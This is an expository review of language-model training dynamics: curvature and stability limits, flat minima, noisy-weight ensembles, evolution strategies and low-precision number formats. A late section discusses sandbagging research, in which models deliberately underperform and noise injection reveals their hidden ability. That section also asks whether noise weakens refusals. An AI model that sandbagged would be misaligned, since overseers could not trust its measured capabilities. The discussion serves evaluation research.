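Language models train on small batches, and the curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch. This variation can make training unstable even when the learning rate η is below 2/λ. Cai and colleagues therefore used simulations to look for the highest stable learning rate. At a given point in a training run, they replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation, cancelled the negative curvature, and trained on this substitute loss with a range of learning rates. In one example, training was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

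At more than 3,000 points tested in over 100 runs, the actual learning rate was often close to the limit. Exceptions occurred with small batches and after large cuts in the learning rate. At the other extreme, runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 exceeded the limit by a factor of about ten on average. These runs continued but ended with a higher loss than runs at lower rates.

Meterez and colleagues disagree about small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate, and found that most of training takes place within a factor of two of the edge at every batch size they tried. The limit applied to the ratio of learning rate to batch size for batches of 1 or 64, which suggests that noise caused the instability, and to the learning rate alone for batches of 1,024. They point out that the simulations by Cai and colleagues ran for at most 50 steps, too few to reveal a slow divergence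 when each step covers little text.

They also found that the quadratic model predicts the real loss well late in training but poorly earlier. For batches of 64, an expansion made after 90% of training predicted the later fall in loss to within 10% for a further 8.4% of the run. One made at the halfway point failed almost immediately.

For larger models, even Hessian-vector products require a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measure critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a single training step raises the loss. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness never exceeds the true sharpness. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, it fell early in training and then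 rose throughout the rest of the four trillion tokens, while the learning rate declined.

This fits the experiments in which cutting the learning rate let the sharpness rise. But *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports similar sharpness in two runs that trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 2,000 further steps, one with a declining learning rate and one with a constant rate. The paper suggests that 2,000 steps were too few or that a change of training data interfered.

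### Do flat minima generalise better?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima should do better on new data. At a flat minimum, the weights can be specified less precisely, so they take fewer bits to describe, and networks with simpler descriptions tend to generalise better. Twenty years later, Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than training with small ones. Flatness could also help because the loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum may be at slightly different weights. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25 in a direction with curvature 50 but by only 0.005 in a direction with curvature 1.

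Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that we can change a network's sharpness without changing the function it computes. Take a single ReLU unit with one weight before it and one after it:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x).

Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) the same for every x, because ReLU(ax) = a · ReLU(x) for any positive a. The same rescaling works for a whole ReLU layer and the layer after it. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Where w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0.

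| | w₁ | w₂ | Output for x > 0 | Sharpness | Limit on the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 1 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 | 0.02 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalise equally well, although one is 50 times as sharp. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine generalisation. It might still correlate with generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, since training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily.

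The two networks are equally sensitive if we measure changes relative to the size of each weight. A 1% change in either weight changes the output by 1% in both networks. Rounding to a floating-point format is roughly a relative change, so it should harm the two networks about equally despite their different sharpness.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed, according to Kalra and colleagues: flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

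#### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ].

Sharpness-aware minimization is adversarial training with the perturbation applied to the weights. Near a minimum, the worst perturbation lies along the sharpest direction, so the method favours low sharpness. The standard algorithm moves a distance ρ up the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This doubles the number of gradient computations. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) lists later variants, including one whose updates don't depend on the scale of the weights, which addresses Dinh's objection.

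Recent evidence suggests that the method benefits language models mainly after pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that it didn't always lower the pretraining loss. But the resulting models kept more of their old abilities for a given amount of new learning, and compression degraded them less. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay had similar effects, as expected if a high learning rate limits sharpness. These benefits don't depend on a link between flatness and generalisation, because fine-tuning and compression both change the weights. The paper still treats sharpness as only a proxy for how well a model withstands these changes.

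How much a model forgets also depends on the direction in which later training moves its weights. Kalra and colleagues computed updates to OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, then measured how far the weights could move along each update before the loss on various tasks rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for pretraining text was ten times as high as for the other tasks. With about 70% pretraining text, the weights could move farthest without raising the loss on any task. In actual fine-tuning runs, about 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

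### Does training happen in the sharp directions?

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few directions of highest curvature. These directions change slowly, over hundreds of steps. The paper suggests that learning may take place almost entirely within them, in which case an optimiser could ignore nearly all of weight space.

However, the gradient can be a poor guide to the directions in which training makes progress. For example, a quadratic loss might have curvature 50 in a sharp direction and 0.01 in a flat one, with a learning rate of 0.04, exactly at the stability limit for the sharp direction (2/50).

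| | Curvature | Error | Gradient | Loss above minimum | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | −0.01 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.996 |

The sharp direction accounts for 96% of the gradient's squared length but only 0.5% of the remaining loss. The error along the sharp direction changes sign at every step without shrinking, so all progress comes from the flat direction. The cosine between the downhill step and the direction to the minimum is 0.2.

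In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), Song, Ahn and Yun tested the claim on real networks. When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the sharp directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed only that part, training worked about as well as with the full update.

The language-model spectrum supports the same conclusion. For a quadratic loss, the loss that can be removed along direction i is the squared gradient component divided by 2λᵢ. Meterez and colleagues found that this amount falls very slowly with i, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) for the Gauss–Newton matrix. If it fell as i^(−0.15) from the first direction onward, the million sharpest directions would contain only about 14% of the removable loss in the ten million sharpest. To keep improving, an optimiser must therefore reduce the loss along a very large number of directions, even though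 its gradient points mostly along a few.

### Small differences early in training

Two training runs with the same data, starting weights and order of examples follow the same path if every calculation is identical. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made an extremely small change to one of two otherwise identical runs. When they made the change early in training, the runs reliably diverged. The runs quickly became much less sensitive to such changes as training went on.

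The distance between two networks' weights isn't enough to tell whether the solutions differ. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move a network far in weight space without changing the function it computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared the networks after matching up their units. They measured the loss barrier too, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. They concluded that small perturbations could lead to distinct minima.

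Such a difference could grow quickly along a sharp direction where training is unstable. If it grew 1.5-fold at each step, like the error in the table for η = 0.05, a difference of 10⁻⁷, which is about the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers near 1, would reach 1 after 40 steps. Rounding early in training can therefore plausibly determine which solution a run reaches, but a different solution need not be worse.

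### The boundary between training and divergence

Real training continues at a learning rate of 2/λ and sometimes well above it, so the learning rate at which training fails altogether is a different limit. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails by training a small network at every point of a fine grid of settings, such as the learning rates of two layers. In every configuration he tried, the boundary was fractal, showing new detail at every magnification over more than ten powers of ten.

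In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the network had 16 hidden units and the training set had 272 examples, the same as the number of weights. The boundary between successful and failed training had a fractal dimension between 1.17 and 1.98, depending on the configuration. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2, so some boundaries were intricate enough to almost fill an area. Near the boundary, a tiny change in the learning rate can decide whether training succeeds, but far from it such a change doesn't affect the outcome.

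This complexity doesn't require a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) studied gradient descent on a simple function with small ripples. It divided the learning rates from 0 to 1.5 into as many as 2³² intervals. In one case, the boundary between convergence and divergence had a fractal dimension of 0.837, so a grid ten times finer would show about seven times as many switches between the two. The dimension changed with the height and spacing of the ripples.

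## Experiments that add random noise to the weights of language models

Large language models keep working after random changes to their weights that are far larger than the changes ordinary fine-tuning makes. Some of the changed copies do better than the original on a given task. Since 2025, researchers have used such copies to improve models without computing a gradient. Their results show that a training step can work even if it follows the gradient only loosely.

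### Noisy copies that beat the original

Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added independent Gaussian noise to every weight of open Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, about a quarter of the size of a typical weight. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the noise vector has a length of about 900.

They define the solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

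δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where s is the score on some task and ε is the noise. The density rose with model size for every margin they tried. The table gives the share of 500 noisy copies that scored at least as well as the original (m = 0). GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers into a target.

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
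|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The right-hand column is less surprising than it looks, because about half of the copies would match or beat the original by chance if the noise changed which questions a model answers correctly but not how many on average. A share of 64% is only moderately above half. The table therefore mainly shows that noise which nearly always damages a small model usually does not harm a large one.

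Copies that beat the original model by a positive margin are stronger evidence that some copies are really better. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If noise turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the score would typically vary by only 0.9 percentage points, so a five-point gain would almost never happen by chance. Gan and Isola found that the density of copies with a gain of 5% also rises with model size.

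#### Specialists

A copy that did well on one task often did badly on another. To measure this, Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1 and called the result spectral discordance. It is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, which they took as a sign that noisy copies of a large model are specialists.

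Chance could also produce part of this result. If the copies of a large model hardly differ in skill, random variation in their scores determines their rankings, so the rankings will be unrelated. But some of the differences must be real, because copies selected on one set of questions also did better on new ones.

To study where useful copies come from, Gan and Isola trained a much smaller network to predict the next value of a curve, then tested noisy copies of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the copies continued the line well. After pretraining on lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line in different ways, and some were right. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise couldn't improve it. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety in the training data has the same effect in language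 models.

### Selecting copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned these findings into a method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each copy on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. The copies don't depend on one another, so a large enough cluster can test them all at once. A run with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors.

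The next table compares RandOpt with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the above-average ones more likely.

| Model | Task | Original | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 39.9% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.8% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
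| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.9% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.8% | 10.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 79.8% | 80.2% | 86.7% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it answers every question 50 times, while the GRPO model answers once. With 50 votes each, GRPO and two other training methods reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model. Without voting, the best noisy copy beat the original model, but by much less than the 50 copies did together.

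Part of the gain also came from correcting the format of answers. On GSM8K, a strict checker rejects a correct number that doesn't come after the required marker. Gan and Isola found that, for a model with 3 billion parameters, RandOpt corrected the format of 19.0% of the answers and the number in another 12.3%, while 0.7% of the answers went from right to wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from format.

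RandOpt needs a good pretrained model. It failed on GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and its scores stayed near zero for untrained networks of every size.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested how much of the network needs noise to produce them. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights, with selection and voting, raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single decoder block, one of the identical units stacked to form the network, gave much of this gain, whichever block they chose. Adding noise to just one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

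They then left the weights alone and added noise only to the logits. Each of the N ensemble members uses the same frozen network and its own random vector ε, with one number per token in the vocabulary:

altered logits = logits + σε.

Each member uses the same vector for every token it produces and every question it answers. If a token's number in the vector adds 0.5 to its logit, the member's odds of choosing that token over one whose logit is unchanged are always 1.65 times what they would be without the vector. Each member therefore has a fixed bias toward some tokens, and researchers can use validation questions to identify the members whose biases suit the task.

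The table compares this method with full-weight noise and with plain voting, in which the original model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling. Plain voting uses no noise vectors and no selection. All scores are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Original | Full-weight noise, 5,000 copies | Logit noise, 1,000 members | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
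| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ROCStories (sentence order) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

With only 1,000 copies, full-weight noise reached 74.7% on MATH-500. When full-weight noise and logit noise each had 5,000 tries, the difference between them was within statistical error for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise did better in three combinations that involved reasoning tasks and worse in three that involved other tasks.

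In the original study, Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for plain voting on Countdown with this model, compared with 92.1% here, although the two groups' scores for the original model are less than two points apart. The apparent advantage of noisy weights on this task was therefore largely due to a weak baseline. A likely cause is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

Selection matters more for weaker models, because their ordinary samples are wrong too often for voting to help. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, plain voting reached 34.3% at its best temperature, while full-weight noise reached 37.4%. The chemistry scores are a poor measure of skill, because the selected ensembles gained partly by naming the most common reaction type more often.

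#### Why noise in the weights acts like noise in the logits

A small change to the weights shifts each logit in proportion to its gradient with respect to the weights. If J is the matrix of these gradients, then

logits(θ + σε) ≈ logits(θ) + σJε.

Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on Countdown. They looked at the places where noise in the weights changed the most likely next token, and counted how often the approximation predicted the same change.

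| σ | Changes that the formula reproduces |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, the value in their own experiments, the noise acts mostly through simple shifts in the logits. Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005. The formula misses more than half of the changes at that noise level, so this analysis doesn't explain the density measurements.

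Image classifiers gave a similar result. Dufour and colleagues added noise to the weights of DINOv3, an image network with 6.7 billion parameters, and fitted a new linear classifier to each noisy copy. On satellite images from regions where the classifier was weakest, this raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while adding noise to the class scores of the unchanged network raised it by 6.2 points. A fixed correction for how often the classifier predicted each class raised accuracy by 3.7 points without any random search.

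#### What remains of the original claim

These experiments refute the claim that the gains depend on expert models lying close to the pretrained weights, because one set of weights produces the same gains through varied answers, selection and voting.

The results of Dufour and colleagues don't refute the measurements of solution density. A noisy copy that beats the original by five points on a task counts as better at it, even if the noise has only changed how likely the model is to produce certain tokens. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights. Their language models had at most 7 billion parameters, whereas the highest densities came from a model with 32 billion. Repeating the density measurement with noise added to the logits, and without voting, would show how many of the better copies score higher only because certain tokens have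 become more or less likely.

### Evolution strategies

RandOpt uses noisy copies once, but an algorithm can also use them to train a single model step by step. At each step, evolution strategies make N copies of the current model θ and add noise σεᵢ to copy i, where every coordinate of εᵢ is a standard Gaussian number. The algorithm measures each copy's reward Rᵢ, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and updates the model:

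θ → θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_N ε_N), with Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R)/σ_R.

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards, and α sets the length of the step. The model moves towards copies with above-average rewards and away from the others. The algorithm needs no gradient, and it can store each noise vector as a single random seed.

For a long time, few people expected evolution strategies to work for models with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they do, with only 30 copies of the model per step. They report that earlier work used 10,000 or more copies, for networks with at most a few million weights. The table gives their results on Countdown. They used the same settings for every model with evolution strategies, but searched for the best settings for each reinforcement-learning run.

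| Model | Original | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies don't always beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same task and reached 74.5% with reinforcement learning (GRPO), 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies, and 78.6% with 300 steps.

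### Better models from worse copies

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this success can't be explained only by good copies being common enough for the algorithm to find some and move towards them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Early on, a sizeable share of the copies beat the current model. Partway through training that share fell to zero, but the model kept improving. They saw the same in OLMo-2 7B and in a small image classifier with 60,000 weights trained from scratch.

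To see how the performance of models with nearby weights changes during training, the researchers made 300 noisy copies of the model at several stages and with several amounts of noise. Before training, more noise spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps, more noise clearly lowered the average. After 500 steps on Sudoku, the copies at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the original model. This fits the high density of solutions around pretrained models, which have not yet specialised in the task. Once training has made the easy improvements, a random change nearly always makes the model worse.

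Noise vectors that did relatively well at a large σ also tended to do relatively well at a small σ, even when every noisy copy at the larger σ was worse than the original model.

#### How much of a step is useful

If the reward is linear near θ, with gradient g, then the reward of copy i differs from the model's by σ‖g‖uᵢ, where uᵢ is the component of εᵢ along the gradient. Since uᵢ is a standard Gaussian, the copy's standardised reward Zᵢ is approximately uᵢ.

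1. Along the gradient, the step is α times the average of uᵢ² over the N copies. The expected value of uᵢ² is 1, so the expected useful movement is α, whatever N and d are.
2. Along any perpendicular direction, εᵢ has an independent component wᵢ, and the step is α times the average of uᵢwᵢ. Each product averages zero and has variance 1, so the step in this direction has mean zero and variance α²/N.
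3. There are d − 1 perpendicular directions, so the irrelevant movement has a length of about α√(d/N).

For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, √(d/N) is about 15,000, so the step moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The cosine between the step and the gradient is about 0.000065, so the two are within 0.004 degrees of perpendicular. A random direction is typically only √30 ≈ 5.5 times less aligned with the gradient. However, it is as likely to lower the reward as to raise it, whereas the useful part of this step has the right sign on average.

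#### When the irrelevant movement is harmless

The irrelevant movement costs something only if the reward curves downwards. Let Q be the matrix of this downward curvature, which is the Hessian of the reward with its sign reversed. As with noise at the minimum of a quadratic loss, a variance of α²/N in each weight lowers the reward by ½(α²/N) tr(Q) on average. The useful movement raises it by α‖g‖. The step therefore helps as long as

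tr(Q) < 2N‖g‖/α.

A hypothetical example shows how every noisy copy of a model can score worse than the original even though the step improves the model. Let σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, as in the experiments, and suppose ‖g‖ = 10 and tr(Q) = 100,000, with the trace spread over a great many directions. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| | Change due to the slope | Average change due to curvature |
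|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | typically 0.010, up or down | −0.050 |
| The combined step | +0.005 | −0.0004 |

A copy would need a uᵢ above 5 to score higher than the model, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. The combined step still raises the reward by almost half a percentage point. Curvature lowers the reward 1/120 as much for the combined step as for a single copy, partly because the step is shorter and partly because most of the noise from 30 copies cancels.

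The example also shows why 30 copies can be enough. The useful movement doesn't grow with the number of copies, so adding more helps only by reducing the share of the gain lost to curvature, which is already just 8%. Ten times as many copies would speed up progress by about 8%. Dailey and colleagues measured the improvement per step on Sudoku with different numbers of copies, and found that it levelled off at around 30.

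Moving towards the best copy alone works less well. The largest of 30 standard Gaussian numbers is about 2.0 on average, so if we shorten the best copy's noise vector to the length of an ordinary step, that step moves the model only 2.0α/√30 ≈ 0.37α along the gradient, compared with α for the weighted sum. In the experiments, training with the best copy alone made progress, but much less than the full update.

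The same arithmetic helps explain why Dufour and colleagues gained little when they averaged the weights of the selected copies instead of letting them vote. Averaging raised the score on Countdown only from 66.6% to 68.4%. The average of the best 50 out of 1,000 copies lies at most about 2σ along the gradient. With α = σ/2, evolution strategies move that far in four steps, and real runs take hundreds of steps.

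#### How much noise to add

With less noise, the copies would stay closer to the model, and some would score higher than it. Dailey and colleagues tried σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025 on Sudoku and got more good copies but much slower training. Along a line through weight space, the score has fine, irregular ripples because a tiny change in the weights can flip an individual answer, and at a small σ these ripples hide the slope.

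In their model, ripples of size σ_ξ reduce the useful movement to

α · σ‖g‖/√(σ²‖g‖² + σ_ξ²).

The useful movement is 0.71α if the ripples are as large as the differences due to the slope, and 0.1α if they are ten times as large. Too large a σ also does harm, because variation in curvature then outweighs the differences due to the slope. The best σ is in between, and in these tasks it was large enough to make every noisy copy worse than the original model.

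### Where the irrelevant movement goes

The useful movement is similar from step to step, so it adds up in proportion to the number of steps T. The irrelevant movement is a random walk, whose length grows only as √T. Hoy and colleagues derived the same split between the two and predicted the total distance moved:

√(α²Td/N).

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With d = 4 billion, the formula matches the measured distance to within 1%. GRPO moved the weights about a hundredth as far.

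| Steps of evolution strategies | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Distance with GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The useful movement over the first 100 steps can't have been much more than 100α = 0.075. This is still tiny next to 87, but the ratio between them has fallen to about 1,150, from about 11,500 for one step, because the irrelevant parts of the steps partly cancel.

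The two methods produced about equally accurate models, although their changes to the weights were almost perpendicular. Accuracy never dropped sharply along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the two models differ mainly in directions that don't affect the trained tasks.

Those directions can affect other abilities. Over the four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The quadratic model predicts a drop proportional to the number of steps, which roughly matches the measured total drops of 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points after each task. With 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model also lost much of its skill on the tasks it had learned earlier.

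Trained and untrained abilities differ because the reward depends only on the current task. If the random walk moves the model in a direction that hurts that task, the reward falls and later steps push the model back. Later steps don't correct movement that hurts only general knowledge, because it doesn't lower the reward. After 400 steps, each weight had moved by about 0.0027, which is larger than the noise added to the copies at any single step (σ = 0.0015).

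The drift doesn't harm every other ability. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 points with GRPO.

### Training from scratch

Pretraining seems to need far more copies. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 copies and concluded that pretraining requires large populations. To make this practical, they built each noise matrix from two thin matrices, which sped up training a hundredfold for models with billions of weights.

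Their model stored all its numbers as 8-bit integers. With the largest population, it predicted text with an average loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained in FP32 by ordinary gradient descent. This shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, but it isn't a fair test of the training methods because the two networks have different architectures.

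The curvature condition may explain the large populations. A pretrained model needs only a small adjustment, and most directions barely affect the task. An untrained model has to learn everything, so it must make progress along many directions and can tolerate little random movement in any of them. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring tr(Q) and ‖g‖ throughout a pretraining run. The number of weights also matters. The small image classifier of Dailey and colleagues learned from scratch with 16 copies, but its irrelevant movement per step was only about 61 times the useful movement.

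Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the update approaches the true gradient as d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is 0.000012, while the fine-tuning runs used σ = 0.001. Because the theorem is about growing d, it can't be used to determine whether one particular σ is small enough. But if a model's noisy copies are all worse than the model itself, the reward is clearly not linear in that region, so the success of fine-tuning doesn't depend on the theorem's condition.

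A fine-tuning step therefore needs very little accuracy in its direction. A cosine of 0.000065 is enough if the useful part of the step keeps the right sign from step to step and the rest lies in directions where the reward is nearly flat. Curvature limits how much random error is tolerable, and this limit applies separately to each ability that the model should keep. The tolerance covers only random errors, since an error of the same length along one of the few sharp directions in the measured spectra could do great damage.

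### Behaviour from safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. It is largely an open question whether such behaviour survives random noise as well as task skill does. The seven tasks used by Gan and Isola and by Dufour and colleagues measure skill, so a noisy copy could keep its score on all of them while refusing harmful requests less often.

Research on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on certain tasks, offers indirect evidence about whether noise weakens refusal. Gan and Isola discuss work by Tice and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that injecting noise can reveal the hidden ability of such models. If so, noise can remove trained underperformance while leaving the skill intact. Refusal might be fragile in the same way, since it also stops a model from using an ability it has. However, one behaviour may be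 much more robust than the other.

Gan and Isola considered and rejected sandbagging as an explanation for their results. Their best argument is that noise also improved the OLMo-3 base model, whose published training data and methods contain no deliberate sandbagging. They also argued that voting should recover most of the ability of a model that sometimes gives wrong answers on purpose, and that their method beat voting. This argument is weaker now that Dufour and colleagues have found that plain voting works about as well as their method on strong models.

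The IFEval result, however, shows that noise does not always degrade behaviour from the last stages of training first. Instruction following also comes largely from later training, but it improved while general knowledge declined.

Scores on ordinary tasks can't show whether noise has changed a model's refusals, because the noisy copies of a large model rank so differently from one task to the next. Evolution strategies don't select for refusals either, unless the reward includes them. Choosing copies by their task scores could even favour those that refuse less, if some refusals lower the scores. Developers who add noise to a model's weights, or train it with evolution strategies, would need to measure its refusals separately before and after.

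## Training runs and stored models with fewer bits per number

Rounding a network's weights adds a small error to each one, much as the noise experiments did. A trained language model tolerates a lot of this error, so developers can store it with very few bits per weight. Training needs more bits because it adds many tiny updates to the weights, and coarse rounding could erase them.

### The size of a rounding error

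If neighbouring values in a number format are Δ apart, rounding to the nearest one changes a weight by at most Δ/2 in either direction. The error e is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its mean is zero and its variance is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with the integral running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2.

When a weight is rounded to the nearest of a set of values spaced Δ apart, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.29Δ. Near 0.02, BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so the typical error is 0.000035. For weights of all sizes, the predicted average change from rounding to BF16 is 0.14%, which matches the figure reported for the weather network Aurora.

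In the quadratic model, noise of variance σ² in every weight raises the loss at a minimum by ½σ² tr(H). Rounding to values spaced Δ apart produces errors with variance of about Δ²/12, so it raises the loss by about Δ² tr(H)/24. Removing one mantissa bit doubles Δ and so quadruples this increase.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a much coarser format from the chip maker NVIDIA. A four-bit number in NVFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which maps the largest of them to 6. If the largest weight in a block is 0.042, a stored 1 represents 0.007, so a weight of 0.02 is stored as 3, which represents 0.021. For Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the typical error is about 0.002, more than 50 times the error with BF16.

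That is within the range of noise that Gan and Isola added to the copies in RandOpt (0.001 to 0.003), so a large language model should keep most of its abilities when stored in four bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives scores for BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the same model. On eleven benchmarks, the differences ranged from −2.4 to +1.9 percentage points and averaged −0.1. However, a few critical weights need to be stored exactly.

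### Updates that round away

Storing a finished model rounds each weight once, but training entirely in BF16 rounds the weights after every update. Most updates are much smaller than the gap between neighboring BF16 values. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) gives the rule that a change smaller than half this gap disappears. For a weight near 0.02, half the gap is 0.00006, so an update of 0.000001 disappears however often it recurs, while FP32 keeps it.

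The table follows a weight that starts at 0.02002, the BF16 value nearest to 0.02, and receives the same update again and again.

| Updates of 0.000001 | Exact sum | BF16 only | BF16 copy of an FP32 weight | BF16 with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02012 | 0.02002 | 0.02014 | 0.02012 ± 0.00011 |
| 1,000 | 0.02102 | 0.02002 | 0.02100 | 0.02102 ± 0.00035 |
| 10,000 | 0.03002 | 0.02002 | 0.03003 | 0.03002 ± 0.0011 |

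The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. The network computes with BF16 copies, while the optimiser adds its updates to the master copy. After 62 updates, the master weight is closer to the next BF16 value, so the BF16 copy moves up by one spacing. The master copy takes four bytes per weight, or 28 gigabytes for seven billion weights.

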